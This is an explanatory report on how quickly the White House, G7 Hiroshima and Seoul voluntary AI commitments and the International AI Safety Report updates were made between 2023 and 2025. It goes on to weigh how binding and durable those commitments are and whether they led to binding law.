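# How fast voluntary AI governance agreements were made from 2023 to 2025, and how well they lasted

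## What the four instruments are and how quickly each was made

AI governance is the laws, standards, policies and promises through which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it takes as long to make as ordinary law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, rival companies rushed to release their own systems, and several governments concluded that they could not wait three years for a first set of rules.

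A fast-track instrument is a governance text that its parties agree on within months, outside the ordinary process for a law or treaty. Four stood out between 2023 and 2025: the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, the Code of Conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul, and the Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report.

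The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts are soft law, meaning rules or promises that set expectations but that no court can enforce directly. If a company promised the White House that it would bring in outside testers and then did not, nobody could sue it for breaking that promise, though a regulator might pursue it under existing consumer law for misleading the public. A company or state that publicly agrees to such a text is a signatory. Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, is a survey of scientific evidence that has no signatories and imposes no duties.

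### The White House commitments

On 4 May 2023 US Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Joe Biden dropped by. According to the White House (2023) readout, the group discussed transparency about AI systems, how to evaluate their safety, and how to protect them from attackers. The executives agreed only to keep talking. At the companies' request, officials then held a second meeting on cybersecurity.

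Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, Biden announced that seven companies had made eight commitments. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in an online archive of AI policy texts, has the companies promising to:

1. test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
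2. share information about risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show users that AI generated a piece of content;
6. report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses;
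7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies helped to write these promises, working on them with the White House for ten weeks, according to Shivaram's (2023) NPR report, *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*. Officials also held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders and consulted 20 other governments. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told Shivaram that technology leaders deserved a seat at the table but that the discussion also needed people without a profit motive.

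Eight more companies took on the same eight commitments on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

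The September text changed which models the commitments covered, which matters for checking compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company some way behind the leaders might have had no covered models. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Under both versions, the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

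### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU takes part in its meetings. Japan chaired it in 2023. In a communiqué issued on 20 May at their Hiroshima summit, the leaders told ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process". *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) reprints the passage, which called for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year but did not mention a code of conduct.

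A working group of officials negotiated the code over the summer. Yoichi Iida of the Japanese communications ministry chaired it, according to his speaker profile at the conference Asia Tech x Singapore. In July and August, staff at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that does much of the G7's analytical work, compiled a report on risks and opportunities. On 7 September the ministers met by video for one hour and adopted a statement with ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI (G7, 2023).

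Public consultation was short. On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on the draft, posted as *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023). The law firm Covington (2023) said that comments were due by 20 October and that G7 members would compile the code afterwards. The G7 leaders welcomed the finished Code on 30 October in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

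The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions with explanatory notes. Eight of them correspond one for one to the White House commitments, from testing before release to work on the world's greatest challenges. The other three cover risk management policies (action 5), international technical standards (action 10), and training data quality and the protection of personal data and intellectual property (action 11). Action 11 had no counterpart among the ten principles of September, when the ministers said only that they would keep considering copyright and data protection.

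That overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Washington consulted 20 governments on its commitments, including all six other G7 members, and the White House said in July that it wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima process. The ministers' September draft calls for developers to report "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is close to the wording of the American fact sheet. So the G7 negotiators began with a text that their governments had already seen and seven leading companies had accepted.

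The Code also differs from the White House text in that governments agreed it and then called on developers to commit to it. Their statement of 30 October came with no list of companies. The notes to the eleven actions mostly list what organizations "should" do or are "encouraged" to do. The G7 governments also promised to develop tools to monitor whether organizations followed the Code, and the OECD launched a voluntary reporting system for that purpose in February 2025.

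### The Seoul commitments

The United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK jointly hosted its successor, the AI Seoul Summit, mostly online on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. More organizations joined later, and the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists additions up to 7 February 2025.

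In the full text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the companies first reaffirm a list of "current best practices", which condenses all eight White House commitments. New material follows in eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

Outcome 1, which takes up five of the eight paragraphs, is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A signatory assesses risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if it cannot, including, in the extreme case, not developing or deploying the model. It also keeps investing in its ability to do these things. Outcome 2 is accountability inside the company, with assigned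 roles and enough resources. Outcome 3 is openness towards outsiders. Signatories publish what they do, except for sensitive information, and explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

Each company committed to put all this in a safety framework, a published policy on how it will measure and limit severe risks from its frontier models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

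The two governments did not say who drafted the commitments, and there is no first-hand account of the negotiation comparable to the one Biden's aides gave reporters in 2023. The origins of the ideas are easier to trace. Anthropic published a policy with capability thresholds and matching safeguards in September 2023. Before Bletchley, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and in late October 2023 it issued guidance, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, that described the same approach under the name "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI published its own framework in December. The central mechanism had therefore been written down months before officials and companies prepared for Seoul, in part by companies that later signed the commitments.

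### The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

Governments at Bletchley also backed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. About 100 independent experts contributed, and an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations commented on the drafts. The assessment summarizes what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce those risks, but makes no policy recommendations.

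The project has published two kinds of short document besides the full report. The "interim report" of 17 May 2024 came out just before the Seoul summit and was a preliminary version of the first full edition, which replaced it on 29 January 2025. The project also issues Key Updates between full editions, to cover developments too recent for the last one. Two appeared in 2025, on 15 October and 25 November.

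### How long each took

Measured from a natural starting event to publication, the intervals are these.

| Text | Start | End | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 4 May 2023: meeting with four chief executives | 21 July 2023: seven companies announced | 78 days (about 11 weeks) |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | 20 May 2023: G7 leaders' communiqué | 30 October 2023: leaders welcome the Code | 163 days (over 5 months) |
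| Seoul commitments | 2 November 2023: end of the Bletchley summit | 21 May 2024: 16 companies announced | 201 days (about 6.5 months) |
| First Key Update | 29 January 2025: first full edition | 15 October 2025: publication | 259 days (about 8.5 months) |
| Second Key Update | 15 October 2025: first Key Update | 25 November 2025: publication | 41 days (about 6 weeks) |

These figures depend a good deal on which start and end dates are used. The White House interval varies least. NPR reported ten weeks of joint work, and Biden mentioned "two months" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), both of which are close to the calendar count.

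The start and end dates for the Hiroshima Code are less definite. The G7's digital ministers had already discussed AI governance on 29 and 30 April 2023, and counting from then to the Code's release gives six months. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* treats the Code as part of a larger policy framework that ministers endorsed on 1 December, which brings the total to seven months. Someone who wanted to stress haste could instead count from the ministers' draft of 7 September to the Code's release and get 53 days.

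The Seoul summit turned practices that a few companies already had into a promise by 16, which is a smaller job than inventing them. Counting from Bletchley gives half a year, but suggests that companies and officials worked out a system of thresholds in that time. Counting from Anthropic's policy of September 2023 gives eight months, and the first part of the Seoul text goes back to the White House announcement, ten months before the summit.

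The rows for the Key Updates need the most caution because they show the gaps between publications, which include time not spent drafting. The first full edition, which appeared about 15 months after Bletchley, is a better comparison.

### Why it could go so fast

The participants themselves credited political will. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, recalled the president telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace" (Boak and O'Brien, *Biden signing new AI order*, Associated Press, 2023). Zients explained that government had been slow to deal with social media and that the administration did not want to chase another technology (Axios, *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023). Several features of the agreements also made them easy to finish, as urgency alone would not have produced a text in eleven weeks.

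Each agreement needed the consent of only a few parties. The White House began with four companies and finished with seven. The G7 process had eight participants, counting the EU, and the OECD did the preparatory writing. At the Seoul summit, a much larger group worked on a problem related to the companies' commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on shared risk thresholds, but they agreed only on an ambition to develop those thresholds later. The 16 companies could promise more because each would set its own thresholds, so they didn't have to agree on a common threshold.

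Some of the companies were also already doing things they promised to do. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that many AI companies already practised red-teaming, which means simulating attacks on or misuse of a system to find its weak points. This saved time, since nobody had to design a new practice or work out its cost. It also makes the effect of the commitments hard to measure. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company changed anything after signing.

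Two of the texts had summit deadlines. The Seoul commitments had to be ready for 21 May 2024. The Hiroshima communiqué set a deadline of the end of 2023, and *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process* (2023), by the consultancy Access Partnership, describes a Japanese timetable in which the final report would reach the leaders in November or December. The leaders welcomed the Code slightly earlier, two days before the British summit at Bletchley opened, and mentioned that summit in their statement. The approaching summit may well have hurried them, though none of the participants' statements confirms it. The White House commitments had no summit deadline but were the quickest of the three, so such a deadline cannot have been essential.

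Finally, no parliament had to approve anything. A treaty normally has to be ratified by each state under its own constitution, and a statute needs a majority in a legislature. The companies put their White House promises into effect on the day of the announcement. But texts that need no ratification can still take a long time. The same administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was just as unenforceable, and by Shivaram's account it took a year to put together. Binding measures can also be made quickly. On the day the G7 leaders welcomed the Code, Biden signed an executive order that obliged leading developers to share safety test results with the government. He issued it under a law already in force and needed nobody else's signature. The pace seems to have depended more on how many people could block a text than on its legal status.

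The drafters also saved time by leaving the hardest matters for later. The Associated Press noted in July 2023 that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account (*Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, Federal Times, 2023). The G7 put off monitoring, and the Seoul signatories put off setting thresholds until they published their frameworks. Counting the time until these gaps were filled would give much longer totals. For Hiroshima, that took more than 20 months from the communiqué to the launch of the OECD's reporting system.

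### Terms for judging the texts

"Voluntary" covers a wide range of agreements. Scholars of international agreements use a more precise measure called bindingness, which is how far a text commits its signatories. It has three parts.

Obligation is the degree to which a text creates a duty. The Seoul companies "undertake" to publish a safety framework, which is stronger wording than the Hiroshima Code's encouragement to share research. Precision is how clearly a text fixes what counts as compliance. A promise to publish a framework by a certain summit is precise, unlike a promise of "investing in cybersecurity". Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. Delegation means that someone other than the signatory checks or enforces the promise, as when a law gives a regulator the power to inspect. At launch, delegation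 was the weakest part of all three agreements. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that under the G7 principles, people harmed by an AI system would have no regulator to complain to and no court to go to.

Implementation means that a signatory has done what the text says and there is evidence of it. For example, a company implements the safety framework part of the Seoul commitments by publishing its framework, not by saying it has an unpublished one.

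Durability is how long a text keeps shaping conduct, which can differ from how long it stays formally in place. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, but, as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody undid the commitments that companies had made to the White House. That doesn't show that companies still acted on them. At the outset, Zients told Axios that Congress would have to legislate to "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". Turning a voluntary practice into binding law in this way is called hardening.

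Six labels describe what can happen to a promise. The examples are all about an imaginary company that has promised to pay outsiders who report flaws in its AI models.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | The signatory does what it promised, and evidence shows it | The company opens the scheme and publishes the terms |
| Partly implemented | The signatory does some of it | The scheme covers the company's website but not its AI models |
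| Weakened | The signatory or the drafters loosen the wording | "Will pay" becomes "may consider paying" |
| Replaced | A new text takes over | The company signs a later agreement with different rules on reporting flaws |
| Absorbed into law | A legislature or regulator makes the practice a duty | A statute requires every large developer to run such a scheme |
| Lapsed | Nobody observes or maintains the promise any longer | The company closes the scheme and puts nothing in its place |

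Several of these labels can apply to one agreement, because its signatories may keep one promise, weaken another and forget a third.

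## Three views of what the speed bought

Writers on AI policy have drawn three conclusions from the quick agreements. Some think governments got them quickly by asking for almost nothing. Others see them as an early stage of lawmaking and judge them by what comes next. A third group thinks speed matters less than how exact the promises are and who checks them. Several of the essays discussed here appeared in autumn 2026, after President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord on superintelligence. Their arguments apply to the agreements of 2023 to 2025 only where those agreements share the accord's features.

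### Empty promises

A text that every company will sign within weeks probably requires little that any of them would refuse. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the White House commitments for this reason a few days after their announcement. "We really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies," she told Tech Brew (2023). She thought the government should regulate in the public interest.

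The gaps in the White House text give this argument some support. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, Ee and O'Brien list what the companies left out. The seven companies disagreed about whether to publish model weights. Meta had released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and modify, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. Under the text, they would release weights "only when intended", but it gives no guidance on how to decide this or on how safety test results should affect a decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien do not conclude that the commitments were empty, and they leave open whether the text would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

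Connor Martin makes the case from his experience drafting agreements that bind companies. He was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, any agreement it makes with a company to reduce such a risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies that test to the 2026 accord. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. He writes that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

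Martin considers the accord close in spirit to the 2023 White House commitments, though he notes that the commitments were more detailed. The Hiroshima Code's wording, like the accord's, is too loose to pass his test. The White House and Seoul texts do better on wording but fail it on monitoring and enforcement.

Martin's other objection is about money, and better wording would not answer it. He separates whether companies should slow down to work on safety from whether they will. Staff and computing power that go into making models more controllable cannot also go into making them more capable. A company will therefore move resources to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability, and a pledge without a penalty does not change what either dollar earns. He notes that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6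 billion.

Competition makes the problem worse. When one company weakens its safety standards, its rivals have a market incentive to do the same, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates several kinds of AI governance on six criteria. The paper rates the AI companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four criteria and "strained" on the other two. It also credits these companies with spending more on safety than any law required, which suggests that penalties are not their only motive.

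The remaining premise is that pledges do harm because they take pressure off lawmakers. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea outside AI with experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when firms adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If the same holds for AI, the long list of signatories that the British government celebrated at Seoul would have done more than any other part of the announcement to reduce demand for regulation. But the experiments measured that demand rather than laws passed, and people may feel differently about AI than about pollution. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of how firms, activists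 and regulators respond to one another, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The same objection applies to Seoul, where each company set its own risk thresholds.

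Martin's comparison has one weak point. His committee has legal authority over the deals it reviews, so a company that wants its deal to go through has a reason to accept hard terms. The White House had no such authority over AI companies in July 2023. Critics can reply that this is why the government should have sought a law.

### A first stage

Supporters of the quick texts agree that no court can enforce them but think they still have value, and scholarship on international agreements gives this view some support. The classic work, by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, treats hardness as a matter of degree, measured by the three parts of bindingness. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts that definition and surveys the arguments built on it. Rationalists think states choose softer or harder forms to suit the situation. A soft text is easier to agree on, and it is useful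 when nobody knows whether a rule will still be a good one later. Constructivists think states form their interests by dealing with one another, and they often favour soft law because the parties can develop shared norms without worrying about litigation. Both schools think that soft and hard law can build on each other.

Applied to AI, the argument begins with a shared vocabulary. If 16 companies publish documents on the same topics, outsiders can at least compare them. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), GovAI director Ben Garfinkel said he expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards, help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and support informed policymaking. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said in the same release that governments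 and the public lacked the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models.

The next premise is that it's better to try a practice before writing it into law. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, though he also sets out the case against it. He writes that legislators who regulate AI in advance have to deal with barely studied harms and new safeguards, and that their mistakes can do serious harm. His example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects. A voluntary trial gives lawmakers some evidence that a rule will work and won't backfire.

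Wildeford describes a usual order of events. A single company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did in 2023. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as at the White House and Seoul. Companies work out how to meet the goals, and the workable methods become standard in the industry. If too few companies follow these methods, or the methods are insufficient, a legislature can make them compulsory and add to them. His precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and US regulators later built formal rules on them.

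Supporters argue that voluntary texts give legislators something to copy. Later laws did draw on company safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI post. Supporters also say that promises can have legal effects before a statute exists. Wildeford points to negligence law, where courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, so a practice that began as a promise can become the standard in a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also act against deceptive and unfair practices. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* argues that the promised testing and reporting would produce documents that the agency could use as evidence.

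In the UK government press release, Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, called the Seoul commitments an important step but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". By saying "accompanied", he demanded more than a promise of later legislation. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, one of the signatories, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

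So supporters need binding law to follow. Mingyan Liu makes this point in the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026). She writes that soft law is fast and flexible, and lets the people it will govern help write it. But she argues that it was never meant to be permanent, and that a government that treats it that way may end up with ten years of promises and no way to hold anyone to account.

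Two serious objections to this view come from its own sources. Wildeford notes that aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. The usual method also relies on learning from accidents. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody alive to pass one. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would, at the risk of making bad trade-offs.

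The other objection is that soft law can work against hard law. Shaffer and Pollack think earlier scholars assumed too quickly that the two either replace or support each other. States and companies that dislike an existing rule may promote a softer text to undermine it. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to clash when those states disagree, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food. On this account, the G7 negotiations of 2023 could have led to either support or conflict between the two kinds of law. The EU was then working on a binding AI Act, while Washington was relying largely on company promises.

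### Design before speed

The third group thinks haste explains little. An agreement written quickly can last if its duties are exact and someone outside the company checks them, and one written slowly can fail without those features. The three parts of bindingness can vary separately, so a promise that no court will enforce can still have a deadline, a test for success and an outside auditor.

The White House commitments had no mechanism for monitoring them or for telling the public about progress. Wang and colleagues call this a "key design flaw" and make three recommendations for future texts.

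The first is precision, which means that a commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The White House companies, for example, promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what that involved. The researchers gave Meta credit for its partnerships with child protection organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored the companies independently and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or about 76%. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main cause of their disagreements.

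They also want commitments to fit the company. All 16 signatories took on essentially the same list, so companies that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights. Voluntary commitments do not have to be uniform. In 2024, the White House obtained voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations, reflecting the platforms they run.

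The last recommendation is public verification. Wang and colleagues suggest a deadline of six months after signing for their proposed company reports. None of the three changes would need an act of parliament.

Others who share the diagnosis want stronger remedies. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* asked the White House signatories to set up interim reports and independent audits, and to agree with civil society on consequences for companies that fall short. It added that this would be no substitute for legislation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the new accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. When AI companies offered the G7 a common system for setting standards in 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided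 governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) draws a similar limit from financial regulation, and would give industry bodies a narrow role under public oversight.

These writers disagree about how much checking is enough. A voluntary text can be well designed if publicity and audits can hold companies to their promises. But if only the state can do that, no purely voluntary text can be well designed, and this view is close to that of the critics who call the promises empty.

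Some historical evidence supports the design view. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. But both industries also have powerful public regulators, so the examples cannot show what voluntary bodies would achieve alone. As for slow texts that fail, Shaffer and Pollack describe a school of scholars who study the gap between law in the books and law in action, and who hold that even domestic law varies greatly in how much it changes behaviour.

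The main problem with this view is that design and speed may be linked. Companies that accepted vague promises in eleven weeks might have refused exact ones, or argued about them for a year. Seoul is a partial counterexample, because the promise to publish safety frameworks was exact, though it let each company set the thresholds inside them.

### Where the views part

Much of the evidence fits all three views. A company that publishes a safety policy might be doing something easy, taking a first step towards regulation, or responding to a promise with a clear deadline. Four questions separate the views better, because on each, some findings would count against one view but not the others.

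| Question | Would count against "empty promises" | Would count against "a first stage" | Would count against "design before speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would more time have brought legal force? | Slower talks on the same subjects also ended without binding rules | A binding rule was within reach, and the quick text delayed or displaced it | Slower talks regularly produced binding rules that lasted, while quick texts failed however well their drafters designed them |
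| Did companies act? | After signing, companies took up costly practices that they had not had before | Companies mostly ignored the texts, so nobody learned which practices work | Companies kept vague promises as often as exact ones that outsiders could check |
| Did costly promises survive? | A company delayed or withheld a valuable model because of its promise | Companies loosened their promises before any legislature could build on them | Companies dropped exact, checkable promises as readily as vague ones |
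| Did the content reach law? | Legislatures turned the promises into duties, including some that companies had resisted | Legislatures passed nothing on these subjects, or drew on other sources | Legislatures copied vague promises as readily as exact ones |

The question about time is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what a longer deadline in 2023 would have produced. The best substitute is evidence from slower negotiations on similar subjects in the same years. Even if those also failed to produce binding rules, critics could reply that the quick pledges might already have reduced the pressure for such rules.

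The 16 White House signatories scored 53% on average in the study by Wang and colleagues. The study counted what companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024, whether or not signing had prompted it. Promises to do something new by a fixed date are therefore better evidence of an agreement's effect than promises to continue existing work.

A company can change a costly promise for good or bad reasons, so revisions are hard to interpret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats companies' freedom to revise their commitments on their own as a weakness. Williams and Freund want safety frameworks to change as risks grow, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it will not follow. Revisions that demand more of the company, or replace a rule that did not work with a better one, fit the idea of a first stage. The critics predict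 that companies will instead remove safeguards just as they become expensive.

A law that resembles an earlier pledge may not have come from it, since both could have drawn on the same company policy. If a statute requires only what companies were already doing, supporters can say the legislature adopted a tested practice, while critics can say the pledge limited what lawmakers asked for. Drafting records and the duties that lawmakers added or removed are better evidence of a pledge's influence than similar wording.

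## Whether slower drafting would have produced binding rules

The quickest of these agreements isn't the weakest, which suggests that haste didn't make them weak. The White House and seven companies finished their text in 78 days, less than half the time the G7 needed for the Hiroshima Code, yet the White House text is firmer.

### How firmly the three texts bind

None of the three creates a legal duty, so all would score zero for obligation on a strict legal test. The ratings below are judgments of how strong a duty the wording expresses, and readers can use the quoted words to dispute them.

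| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Medium: companies "commit", but only "intend" the promises to last | Low to medium: outsiders can check a few items but not most | None: nobody has the job of checking |
| Hiroshima Code | Low: "voluntary guidance" on what organizations "should" do | Low: "as appropriate", "where technically feasible" | Low: governments promise to propose "monitoring tools" later |
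| Seoul commitments | Medium to high: companies "undertake" to act and "commit not to" deploy in the extreme case | Medium: a framework is due by a set date, but each company sets its own limits | Low: companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part |

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's full version of the commitments, contains some fairly concrete promises. Companies agree to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses, and to publish a report on each significant new model they release within the document's scope. Other promises are almost impossible to break, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The companies also promised to bring in outside experts, but these experts would test the models rather than check whether the companies kept their commitments.

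The Hiroshima Code qualifies nearly everything, using "as appropriate", "where appropriate" or a close variant more than a dozen times in eight pages. The G7 governments also left each jurisdiction free to carry out the actions in its own way. In a few places the Code says organizations "commit" to things such as investing in tools that reduce risks, which is odd because governments wrote the document and no company had signed it.

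The Seoul text has the strongest single promise of the three, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds. It is also the only one to say that thresholds should be precise enough for outsiders or the company itself to assess whether a model has crossed them. Two clauses in the text, which AGORA reproduces, soften these commitments. Companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is acceptable, so each company judges its own case. Their approaches also "may evolve in the future", provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons.

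The International AI Safety Report doesn't belong in this table because it has no signatories or duties to rate. It makes more sense to ask whether it was accurate and up to date, and whether officials used it.

Weak enforcement was normal in AI soft law long before 2023. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 soft law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. About 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Even that figure is generous. *Soft law 2.0*, a longer account of the same survey, shows that it counts internal measures such as staff training, budgets and committees, as well as outside checks such as third-party verification. The survey does not compare quickly written programmes with slowly written ones. But all 634 predate ChatGPT, so the rush that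 followed its release cannot explain why so few mentioned such mechanisms.

### Binding texts, fast and slow

The more direct test is to set the three texts beside others that differ in speed or legal force.

| Instrument | Months to adoption | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 2.5 | None | No formal end |
| Executive Order 14110 | 3 | Bound US agencies and some AI developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
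| Hiroshima Code | 5.5 | None | Still in use, with voluntary reporting through the OECD |
| Seoul commitments | 6.5 | None | No formal end; safety frameworks fell due in February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 9 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | In use |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 25 | Binds states that ratify it | Not in force |
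| EU AI Act | 38 | Binds companies and public bodies | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |

The starting points are not quite comparable. The count for the executive order begins in July 2023, when the White House promised one. The count for the Code of Practice begins with the opening meeting of the drafting process in September 2024, the convention's with the first meeting of the negotiating committee in April 2022, and the AI Act's with the Commission's proposal in April 2021. Preparatory work on the convention began in 2019, so counting from then would also be fair.

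**Executive Order 14110.** In its July 2023 fact sheet on the company commitments, also preserved in AGORA, the Biden administration promised an executive order and "bipartisan legislation". President Biden signed the order 101 days later. Most of it consisted of instructions to federal agencies. To make leading developers report their safety tests, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. So the administration wrote a binding text almost as fast as the voluntary one.

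Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so the voluntary commitments formally outlasted it.

Unlike the three voluntary texts, the EU AI Act imposes legal duties and gives regulators power to investigate and fine. The EU adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that, on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

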